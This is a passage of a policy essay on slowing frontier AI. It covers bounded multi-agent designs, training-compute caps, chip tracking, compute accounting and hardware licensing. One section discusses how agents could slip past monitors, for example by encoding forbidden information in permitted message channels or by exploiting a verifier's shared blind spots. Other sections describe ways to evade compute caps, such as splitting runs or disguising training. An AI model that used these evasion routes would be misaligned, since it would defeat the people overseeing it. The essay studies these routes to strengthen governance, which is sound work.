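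The first premise is only partly true, because groups of agents are not always better than one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, relative to a single agent, the performance of groups ranged from 81% higher on financial reasoning that divides easily to 70% lower on planning in which each step depends on the last. Coordination also helped less when the single agent was better. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can run hundreds of small experiments in parallel, but deciding what to try next depends on everything learned so far. Combining specialist systems would therefore probably speed up the experiments much more than the decisions about what to try next.

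### The designers' replies

Hyland and colleagues accept that the agents' capabilities can recombine and that safety depends on how the agents interact. But they argue that this recombination has to pass through messages, tool calls and approvals, which a monitor can inspect. In a single large model, the corresponding steps happen among the weights, where they are hard to read.

They also accept that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. If P₁ to Pₙ are the promises that the individual agents keep, and G is the safety of the system, then in general

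P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G.

For example, a verifier might correctly approve ten messages that are each harmless but together reveal a secret. Hyland and colleagues call for theorems that state when local guarantees combine into a global one. Until those exist, they write, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

The coordinator is another weak point. If it sees everything and can command every other agent, it becomes the kind of single powerful system the design was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues propose giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several of them check one another, and referring critical decisions to people.

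Other designers would also limit the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues would keep markets of agents apart from the open internet and have people approve outputs that affect the real world. Aguirre would cap the rate of computing for a whole system of connected models and software, so that splitting it into smaller models would not raise the cap.

These replies are fairly convincing when a company wants to keep the parts separate and the concern is that they might recombine by accident. They are much weaker when the company wants to escape a slowdown, because it owns the agents, the interfaces and the monitor.

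### Evidence and costs at frontier scale

Hyland and colleagues propose a research program but do not present a working system. They observe that frontier developers already build multi-agent systems, but that nobody designed the emerging networks of agents to be bounded. The agents are mostly general models with different instructions and tools. Existing products therefore show that dividing work among agents is practical, but they don't show that a company could do without a general model.

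It is also unclear how to make the limited agents. Hyland and colleagues do not know whether a developer can restrict one ability, such as the depth of an agent's planning, without the agent compensating in another way. They leave open whether to build limited agents from scratch or to specialize a general model and then constrain it. In one arrangement they describe, a general model discovers how to do a task, and a narrower agent then stores and repeats the procedure. The general model still exists, so a slowdown would have to limit it by other means.

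Hyland and colleagues concede that their systems would have less general ability per unit of compute, and that communication and duplicated work can use more compute than the specialists save. The 70% loss on sequential planning suggests how large the loss can be, but that study compared ways of organizing ordinary models, so it did not measure the further loss from removing abilities.

Hyland and colleagues think open-ended research may be among the hardest tasks to divide. This would be an advantage for a slowdown, since a system of limited parts would be worse at AI research than at routine office work. But Hyland and colleagues would give such tasks to more general agents or to people when necessary, and the advantage disappears if the agents get them.

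### Could an outsider check the separation?

A verifier would find some parts of a divided system easier to check than a single large model. The verifier could test whether a retriever meant to return only dates ever returns anything else, read each agent's list of permissions, and inspect the log of who approved an action. These checks are narrow, and most would not require the company to reveal its model weights.

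They would show that the declared system has the declared structure. The verifier would also need to know that no messages take another route, and that the company doesn't run the same agents elsewhere without the interfaces. Permissions and interfaces are software, which the company can change in minutes and change back before an inspection. Logs are weak evidence because the company writes them itself.

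Logs can mislead even when nobody has falsified them. Hyland and colleagues warn that an agent may encode forbidden information in a permitted channel, and that a verifier will miss an error if it has the same blind spot as the agent it checks. Using different models for the agent and the verifier would help, but there would then be more models to examine.

Scientist AI presents a different difficulty because its main safety property lies in how it is trained. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to use what happened after deployment even to choose between saved versions of the predictor. An outsider could not tell from the finished weights whether a developer had broken this rule, and would have to observe the training and every decision about which version to keep.

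### Making a slowdown tolerable

These designs could nevertheless help a slowdown by reducing what people would give up. Aguirre argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI without superhuman general systems. If he is right, a government could stop frontier development and still expect better medicines and cheaper software.

If limited systems supplied most of the commercial value of AI, there would also be less incentive to cheat, so less reliable checks could deter it. When the gain from undetected cheating is nine times the loss from being caught, the chance of timely detection has to be at least 90%. If limited systems reduced the extra gain from a forbidden system until it only equalled the loss, 50% would be enough. But this weakens only commercial motives. A government that wants a decisive military lead would still have a reason to cheat, even if limited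 systems made excellent laboratory assistants.

A reader of Mateusz's proposal similarly objected that a world reasonable enough to settle for limited AI would not be racing in the first place. The reader added that persuading the leading labs would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful systems. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available, so a good alternative might change it. It is reasonable to hope that this would win support, but it would not enable anyone to stop a developer who remains unconvinced. Aguirre therefore backs up the liability scheme with hard caps on compute.

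## A cap on the computing used to train a model

A cap on compute is attractive because a regulator can apply it without knowing what a model can do. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and a dangerous model may already exist by the time they can test it. But they can calculate in advance how much compute the training will take. Models have mostly become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, so the size of a training run gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be.

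Compute is also easier to control than software, which anyone can copy and send across a border at almost no cost. AI chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it.

### From operations to chips

Written as a formula, the rule of six FLOP per weight per token is

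C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations, about two go into the model's prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid this run. Training a model with 80 billion weights on the same data would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap.

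To enforce the cap, a regulator has to work out how long a given number of chips would take to reach it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose training achieves 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Sixteen chips would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips would need about a month. The regulator can therefore mostly ignore a university lab with 16 chips, but not a company with a thousand.

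### The MIRI agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have turned this idea into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
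- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must first report it, hand over the code for review, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can forbid large improvements to them.

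The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to stay below the level at which they expect danger and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They also wrote the definitions to make evasion harder. For example, reinforcement learning counts as training, and a developer can't reduce a run's counted FLOP by switching to a different number format.

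The agreement would also require owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100s) in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if they work together or have a fast enough connection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their two-year estimate is shorter than five years because they assume a faster, less precise number format and 50% efficiency.

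Owners could keep running existing models in the declared facilities under supervision. Verifiers could use inspectors, cameras, power measurements, hardware-enabled mechanisms or recomputation. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

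### A higher cap, or a later pause

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total compute behind any model's output, and would limit the speed of running a model to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. The speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, which would take about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

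When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, no developer had used that much computing to train a model, so developers could have continued for a while. Aguirre concedes that the cap probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption. It is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. The speed limit is a useful addition for that purpose because it covers inference, including by a model that does AI research. The MIRI thresholds cover only training.

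The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, prefers to let development continue under supervision and pause it later. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would scale rapidly in the early 2030s. Developers would pause in the mid-2030s, when models matched human geniuses, and use the time to research how to make AI safe. They would then deploy millions of such models. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each government would set the rules for its own companies and let the other governments check them, without a world regulator.

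Plan A would give up fewer of the benefits of AI than the MIRI agreement, but it requires more of governments, which would have to recognize and agree when models had reached the level at which to pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes all use of compute visible to governments but has no procedure for deciding what to do.

A pause can also make the later danger worse if chips pile up in the meantime. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this compute to dry tinder because it could make AI progress faster and more dangerous once the pause ends. The MIRI draft would partly address this by letting the United States and China limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

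### Counting the chips

All these plans require someone to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print those processors. Two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, assembly and sale to the data center. They would also need access to China's chip industry, which is smaller but growing.

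To account for chips already in use, investigators would start with the sales records of chip designers and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could compare these with what owners declare, then visit the data centers, count the chips and check their serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates both an ownership registry and physical counts as highly feasible within a year. After the first count, cameras and guards at the exits would show whether chips left the building.

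Satellite images and power records help to find large undeclared sites. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size usually has a large building, an electrical substation and a visible heat signature. But Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors probably can't tell AI data centers from other data centers in satellite images, and may confuse them with other industrial buildings. Inspectors can therefore use the images to decide where to look, but someone still has to go inside. In the MIRI plan, inspectors would also visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants with unusually high power use, in case one hides a data center.

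The difficulty rises quickly as clusters get smaller. The MIRI researchers give these figures, assuming efficient training:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
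| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the treaty text requires countries to locate every cluster above 16 chips and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days, while this timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. Many countries would probably miss the legal deadline even if they tried to comply.

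### Accounting for the declared chips

Inspectors who know how many chips a data center has must still check that nobody uses them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of every job the chips do. The verifier confirms as many of these jobs as possible, for instance by recomputing a sample, and adds up the chip time that remains unexplained. If that time is too short for a forbidden run, then none took place on those chips.

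Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or just under 10% of the total. To show that no such run took place that month, the operator therefore has to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours.

But a developer could spread a forbidden run over several months, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unexplained computing time. If 1% of a data center's time goes unexplained each month, the unexplained time adds up to enough for a forbidden run in about ten months. Ten such data centers would reach that total in one month. A forbidden post-training run of 10²³ FLOP would use less than 1% of one data center's computing time for a month.

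The gaps at separate data centers matter because developers can train one model across several sites, as Google did with its early Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 chips and is split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it. A verifier therefore has to account for computing across a whole country, and one poorly monitored site can make the total unreliable.

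Verifiers would also find it hard to confirm the register without seeing secrets. Recomputation requires a data center that both sides trust, and none exists yet. Verifiers could try to recognize training from its power use and network traffic, but a developer might disguise the training by running it 20% slower. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that inspectors could do better if they briefly saw the code for an approved job, recorded its power use, and later checked whether the power use had changed.

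### Undeclared compute

Accounting covers only declared data centers. An owner might not register an old cluster, a smuggler might divert new chips, or a government might build a secret data center. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

A government looking for chips hidden by a private owner can require reporting, search buildings, buy chips from their owners and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign verifiers can't count on any of these powers if the government itself is hiding the chips. They have to rely on satellites, power data, spies, whistleblowers and interviews, and on the right to demand an inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a right, but no country has ever used it.

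In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed data centers called whitesites, which the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

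Whether the missing 1.5% matters depends on the rule. If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 150,000 chips. Under Plan A, a covert project with that many chips would struggle to keep up, because the declared projects would have the other 98.5% and would keep improving for years. Under the MIRI agreement, the declared projects would stop improving. At the speeds in the table, 150,000 hidden chips could break the 10²⁴ cap in about two hours and reach even Aguirre's 10²⁷ in about eleven weeks. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Plan A would face the same problem during its own pause, when the declared projects stop too.

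Hiding 150,000 chips would be hard, though. They would draw over 100 megawatts, so a government would probably have to split them among dozens of sites, each with its own builders and technicians who might talk. No government has tried a search on this scale, so the 98.5% is a forecast. *Additional Research for Plan A* says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty" about them. The plan also assumes that untrackable compute will not become feasible for about ten years.

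### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A training cap limits compute while algorithms and data continue to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. To keep that level out of reach, the threshold would have to fall just as fast, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which by the same estimate cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

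The cap also misses gains from inference, since some models do better when they use more computing on each answer. A model that can do AI research might also find better algorithms without any new training. The MIRI draft relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this ability. That judgment is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of what matters. *Keep the Future Human* concedes much of this, describing compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A large training run for a model that drives cars may be harmless, while a much smaller run with a better algorithm may be dangerous.

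Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training. Their agreement allows exemptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Its technical body could test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how much algorithms had improved, and could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. But an emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could refuse if it benefited from the outdated threshold. Compute is a reasonable basis for a limit that has to start soon, but a fixed threshold will not work for long.

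### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow the improvement in algorithms. The restrictions would cover research on training methods that would greatly increase general capability or cut the compute required, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would allow some of this research under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

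This boundary is difficult to draw. *If Anyone Builds It*, a related treaty draft, defines "Restricted Research" to include any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI more efficient to develop or use, as well as AI research outside machine learning. Under that wording, a programmer who made an existing chatbot cheaper to run could be doing restricted research.

Many people would object that any such research ban intrudes on scientific freedom, and that an authoritarian government could use the monitoring. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They answer that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They hope the research ban can stay fairly narrow. On authoritarianism, they argue that without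 an agreement, superintelligence might give unrivaled power to one to ten people.

The first reply is good if the goal is a halt lasting decades. It is much weaker for a pause of a year or two, which might end before algorithms had improved enough to make home computers dangerous. The second reply will persuade only people who think that someone could soon build a superintelligence and control it.

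Precedents for restricting research are mixed. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

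### Checking what researchers do

Algorithm research can need very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models with public weights. About half took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. That is half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone own without registration, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier also need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

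Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, some of which only support verification or prevent violations. Scher groups them by target, such as covert projects or declared companies, but also comments on how ready they are. Going by those comments, they fall roughly into three levels of readiness:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable with existing institutions (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; signed statements by several employees; clear orders from national leaders; education of researchers; sting operations |
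| Precedents or tools exist, but need new powers or adaptation (11) | International search warrants; auditors in companies; software that monitors employees; record-keeping; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; controlled workplaces; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; code review by AI; secrecy for algorithms and data |
| Need substantial research or much better security (9) | Lie detection; tests for unexplained gains in capability; review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; detection of forbidden experiments on chips; chips that run only approved models; preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread |

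Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services are probably the best means of finding covert projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is a manageable number to watch. Scher guesses that banning the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

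Scher favors automated checks for declared companies. An AI could read all of a company's code and report only whether it contains restricted research, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the AI had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Reviewing large training runs for new methods would also limit what a covert group could gain. The group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large data center to exploit it. If all large data centers are monitored, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method there. This would not work if the group also had a large hidden data center, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

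The verification methods that are most ready mostly depend on people who might talk, make mistakes or leave a paper trail. These methods will become less useful as AI models take over more of the research, because a covert project will need fewer people. Once models can do all the research, the project will need only the models and enough chips to run them. Verifiers would then depend much more on monitoring chips, and the methods for that are the least ready.

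## Chips that enforce limits on their own use

A chip could be made to stop working, or slow down sharply, once its owner went beyond what a license or treaty allowed. This would be simpler than monitoring chips from outside, where inspectors have to work out from logs, power readings and samples what the owner used them for. A built-in limit like this is one type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip or server that reports on or restricts its use. Despite the name, some of these mechanisms need no new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes some that a chipmaker could add by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

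Many of the designs rely on attestation, in which a device signs a statement identifying itself and its software. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and keeps a matching public key. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed. It then uses the secret key to sign a report that identifies the chip and the firmware. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Nvidia designed the feature for cloud customers who share machines and want to keep their data private.

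Attestation gives an outsider information about a chip but does not restrict how the owner uses it. The offline licensing, fixed set and flexHEG designs would restrict that use.

### A license that runs out

Under offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it holds a current license with a valid signature. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because the license is a small file that the owner can load by hand.

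James Petrie, who co-wrote the O'Gara report, has worked out a detailed version. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each controls a circuit the chip needs and checks the license separately, so defeating one block achieves little. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Suppose that a license permits 10²¹ operations. The chip's owner would obtain and use it like this:

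1. The chip generates a random number and outputs it with its own serial number.
2. The owner sends both numbers to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a message that contains the two numbers and the allowance of 10²¹ operations.
4. The owner loads the message. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, adds the allowance to a counter and discards the random number.
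5. The counter falls with every operation.

The serial number prevents the owner from using the license on a second chip, and the random number prevents the owner from loading it twice. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's peak speed, the allowance lasts about 29 days.

When the counter reaches zero, Petrie's security blocks cause faults that make the chip useless until a new license arrives. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed a milder version in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the next 10²¹ operations would take about eight years. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

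This type of license limits how much work a chip does, but not what kind. In a month, a thousand chips with this allowance could do 10²⁴ operations, enough to reach the training cap in the MIRI treaty, or they could answer customers' questions instead. Allowances too small for training would also shut down the customer service. The authority would do better to grant enough for normal business and check how a company used its last allowance before signing the next. Companies would then have a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors.

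The size of the allowance also determines how quickly the authority can stop the chips. If a country with 100,000 licensed chips left an agreement the day after renewing its licenses, it could still do 10²⁶ operations before the chips stopped. Daily licenses would reduce that to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but then a technical failure at the licensing authority could stop every data center within a day.

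### Who signs the next one

Within one country, a regulator could sign the licenses, or a chipmaker could sign them under the regulator's supervision. Whether rival countries would accept the system depends largely on who signs. If the United States alone held the signing key, it could switch off China's chips and exempt its own.

Petrie and colleagues propose requiring licenses to be signed by all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. Requiring every signature protects each member against cheating by the others, but it lets any member stop everyone's chips by withholding its signature. With majority rule among five governments, no single member could block a license, but three could together let one another cheat or cut off the other two.

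Ansari describes a related proposal that would require several parties to approve a large training run before it could start, much as two officers have to approve a nuclear launch. Nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear how the parties would manage the keys, or what should happen if one of them does not respond in time.

### Restricting the links between chips

Training a frontier model takes many chips that exchange data constantly, so a regulator could limit the connections between chips instead of the operations they perform. In RAND's "fixed set" design, a chip has fast links only to an approved group of other chips, called a pod, and slow links to everything else. Ansari reports one proposal, from a US government request for comment, to limit links outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second.

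The pod could use an encrypted interconnect, in which the chips encrypt everything they send to one another with keys that only members of the pod hold. Plugging in an extra chip would be useless, since it could not read the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues note that encryption would also help protect model weights from theft.

In a simple form of training, each group of chips calculates an adjustment to every weight in the model at each step and shares the result with the other groups, so slow links delay every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each group shares 200 gigabytes per step. This takes half a second over a link that carries 400 gigabytes a second, but more than three minutes over a link limited to 1 gigabyte a second, and a long training run has many thousands of steps.

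A pod could still run finished models and train small ones, with the maximum size depending on the number of chips in the pod. At the same speed as before, a pod of 256 H100s would take less than four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but about 310 years to reach 10²⁷. The design therefore suits a high cap much better than a low one. Keeping 10²⁴ FLOP out of reach for years would limit a pod to a few dozen chips at most.

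Better training methods are already weakening this design, because chips can work separately for longer before they share results. Ansari cites research in which startups trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If the 100-billion-weight model could train that way, a 200-second exchange would take up less than a tenth of the time. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up as frontier models advance. But the fixed set does not exist yet, and it might no longer restrict much by the time chipmakers could sell it.

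### A second processor that inspects the work

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both inside a secure enclosure, a casing with sensors that detect attempts to open it. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.

This processor counts the operations and records a fingerprint of the training data, so an auditor can later confirm which data the developer used without reading them. It checks the work against a set of rules and can stop work that breaks them. It also signs a record of what the chip did, which an outsider could check without seeing the model's code or weights. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

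Because the rules are software, the parties to an agreement could change them without making new chips. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if they carried the signatures the agreement required. Governments could lower a training threshold as algorithms improved, or add a rule about a new training method. With a simple operation counter, they would have to keep the original threshold or find another way to detect the new method.

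FlexHEG could also help with compute accounting, in which an owner has to explain how nearly all of the chips' time was used. Signed records from the chips would make this much easier, as long as they covered every chip and did not count the same work twice.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. The processor is also a single point of failure, whereas Petrie's security blocks spread the risk over thousands of places. However, building one strong enclosure is easier than protecting thousands of tiny blocks exposed across the chip.

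A cheaper option is to use the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. RAND suggests adding maximum values set by a license. Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and software can access them. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules, where owners mostly cooperate, and reserve the sealed processor for treaties. That seems sensible, though domestic enforcement would rely more on penalties than on the chip.

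### Twenty mechanisms, eight of them usable now

Ansari surveyed the literature in April 2026 and identified 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Many work outside the chip. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale of technical readiness. Several appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

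| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' records; software that recognizes AI training; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing service to cloud customers; export controls; mandatory reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognizing training that its owner tries to disguise; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial features; limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip; full control of chip production |
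| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations securely on the chip; attestation of a whole training job; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; flexHEG; off-switches; remote disabling; licenses that the chip enforces; attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures; limits on links built into the chip; remote disabling that other countries would accept |

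Eight mechanisms can therefore be deployed now, four of them only partly. Power monitoring, for instance, can show that a site uses a lot of electricity, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. In the text, Ansari adds a ninth that is also partly deployable, controls on chipmaking equipment such as ASML's lithography machines.

None of the deployable mechanisms makes a chip limit its own use. Offline licensing and flexHEG still need research, and the fixed-set mechanism is speculative. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed.

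Ansari based the ratings on published work, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the ratings may understate what chipmakers can do. For example, Ansari rated software location checks as near-term, although Nvidia had announced a product with that ability four months earlier.

### Locating a chip

A verifier who has a register of chips could use location verification to check that they are still where the owner declared them, though this does not limit what the chips do. The method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within four milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 km in total, so the chip is within 600 km. The Chinese mainland is more than 1,500 km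 away, so the chip can't be there.

A slow answer proves much less, since a busy network can delay it. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps data center operators monitor their chips and can indicate which country a chip is in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, customers choose whether to install the software, which uses the chips' privacy features and does not need GPS. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips contain no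 hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

An optional tool helps an honest owner prove where the chips are, but a smuggler will not install it. Legislators in the United States have therefore tried to make some form of checking compulsory.

### The Chip Security Act

American interest in location checks comes mainly from export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the checks as a key proposal for enforcing those controls, which large-scale smuggling undermines. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, originally wanted regulators to also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. That restriction resembles offline licensing.

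In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much weaker version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a software location check, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Under a separate clause, the act does not direct the department to require kill switches, location locks or physical changes to chips for location checks. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

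The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* that an earlier version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mainly to pay the equivalent of ten full-time employees. With so few people, the government would have to leave most of the checking to exporters.

Industry groups nevertheless opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, in March called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its existing product makes Foster's account plausible.

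Other critics think the bill asks for too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. The March version, which Rehman read, required companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under Huizenga's June version, the department could choose whether to require these reports.

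On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which included three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). A day later, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law, was one of the three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

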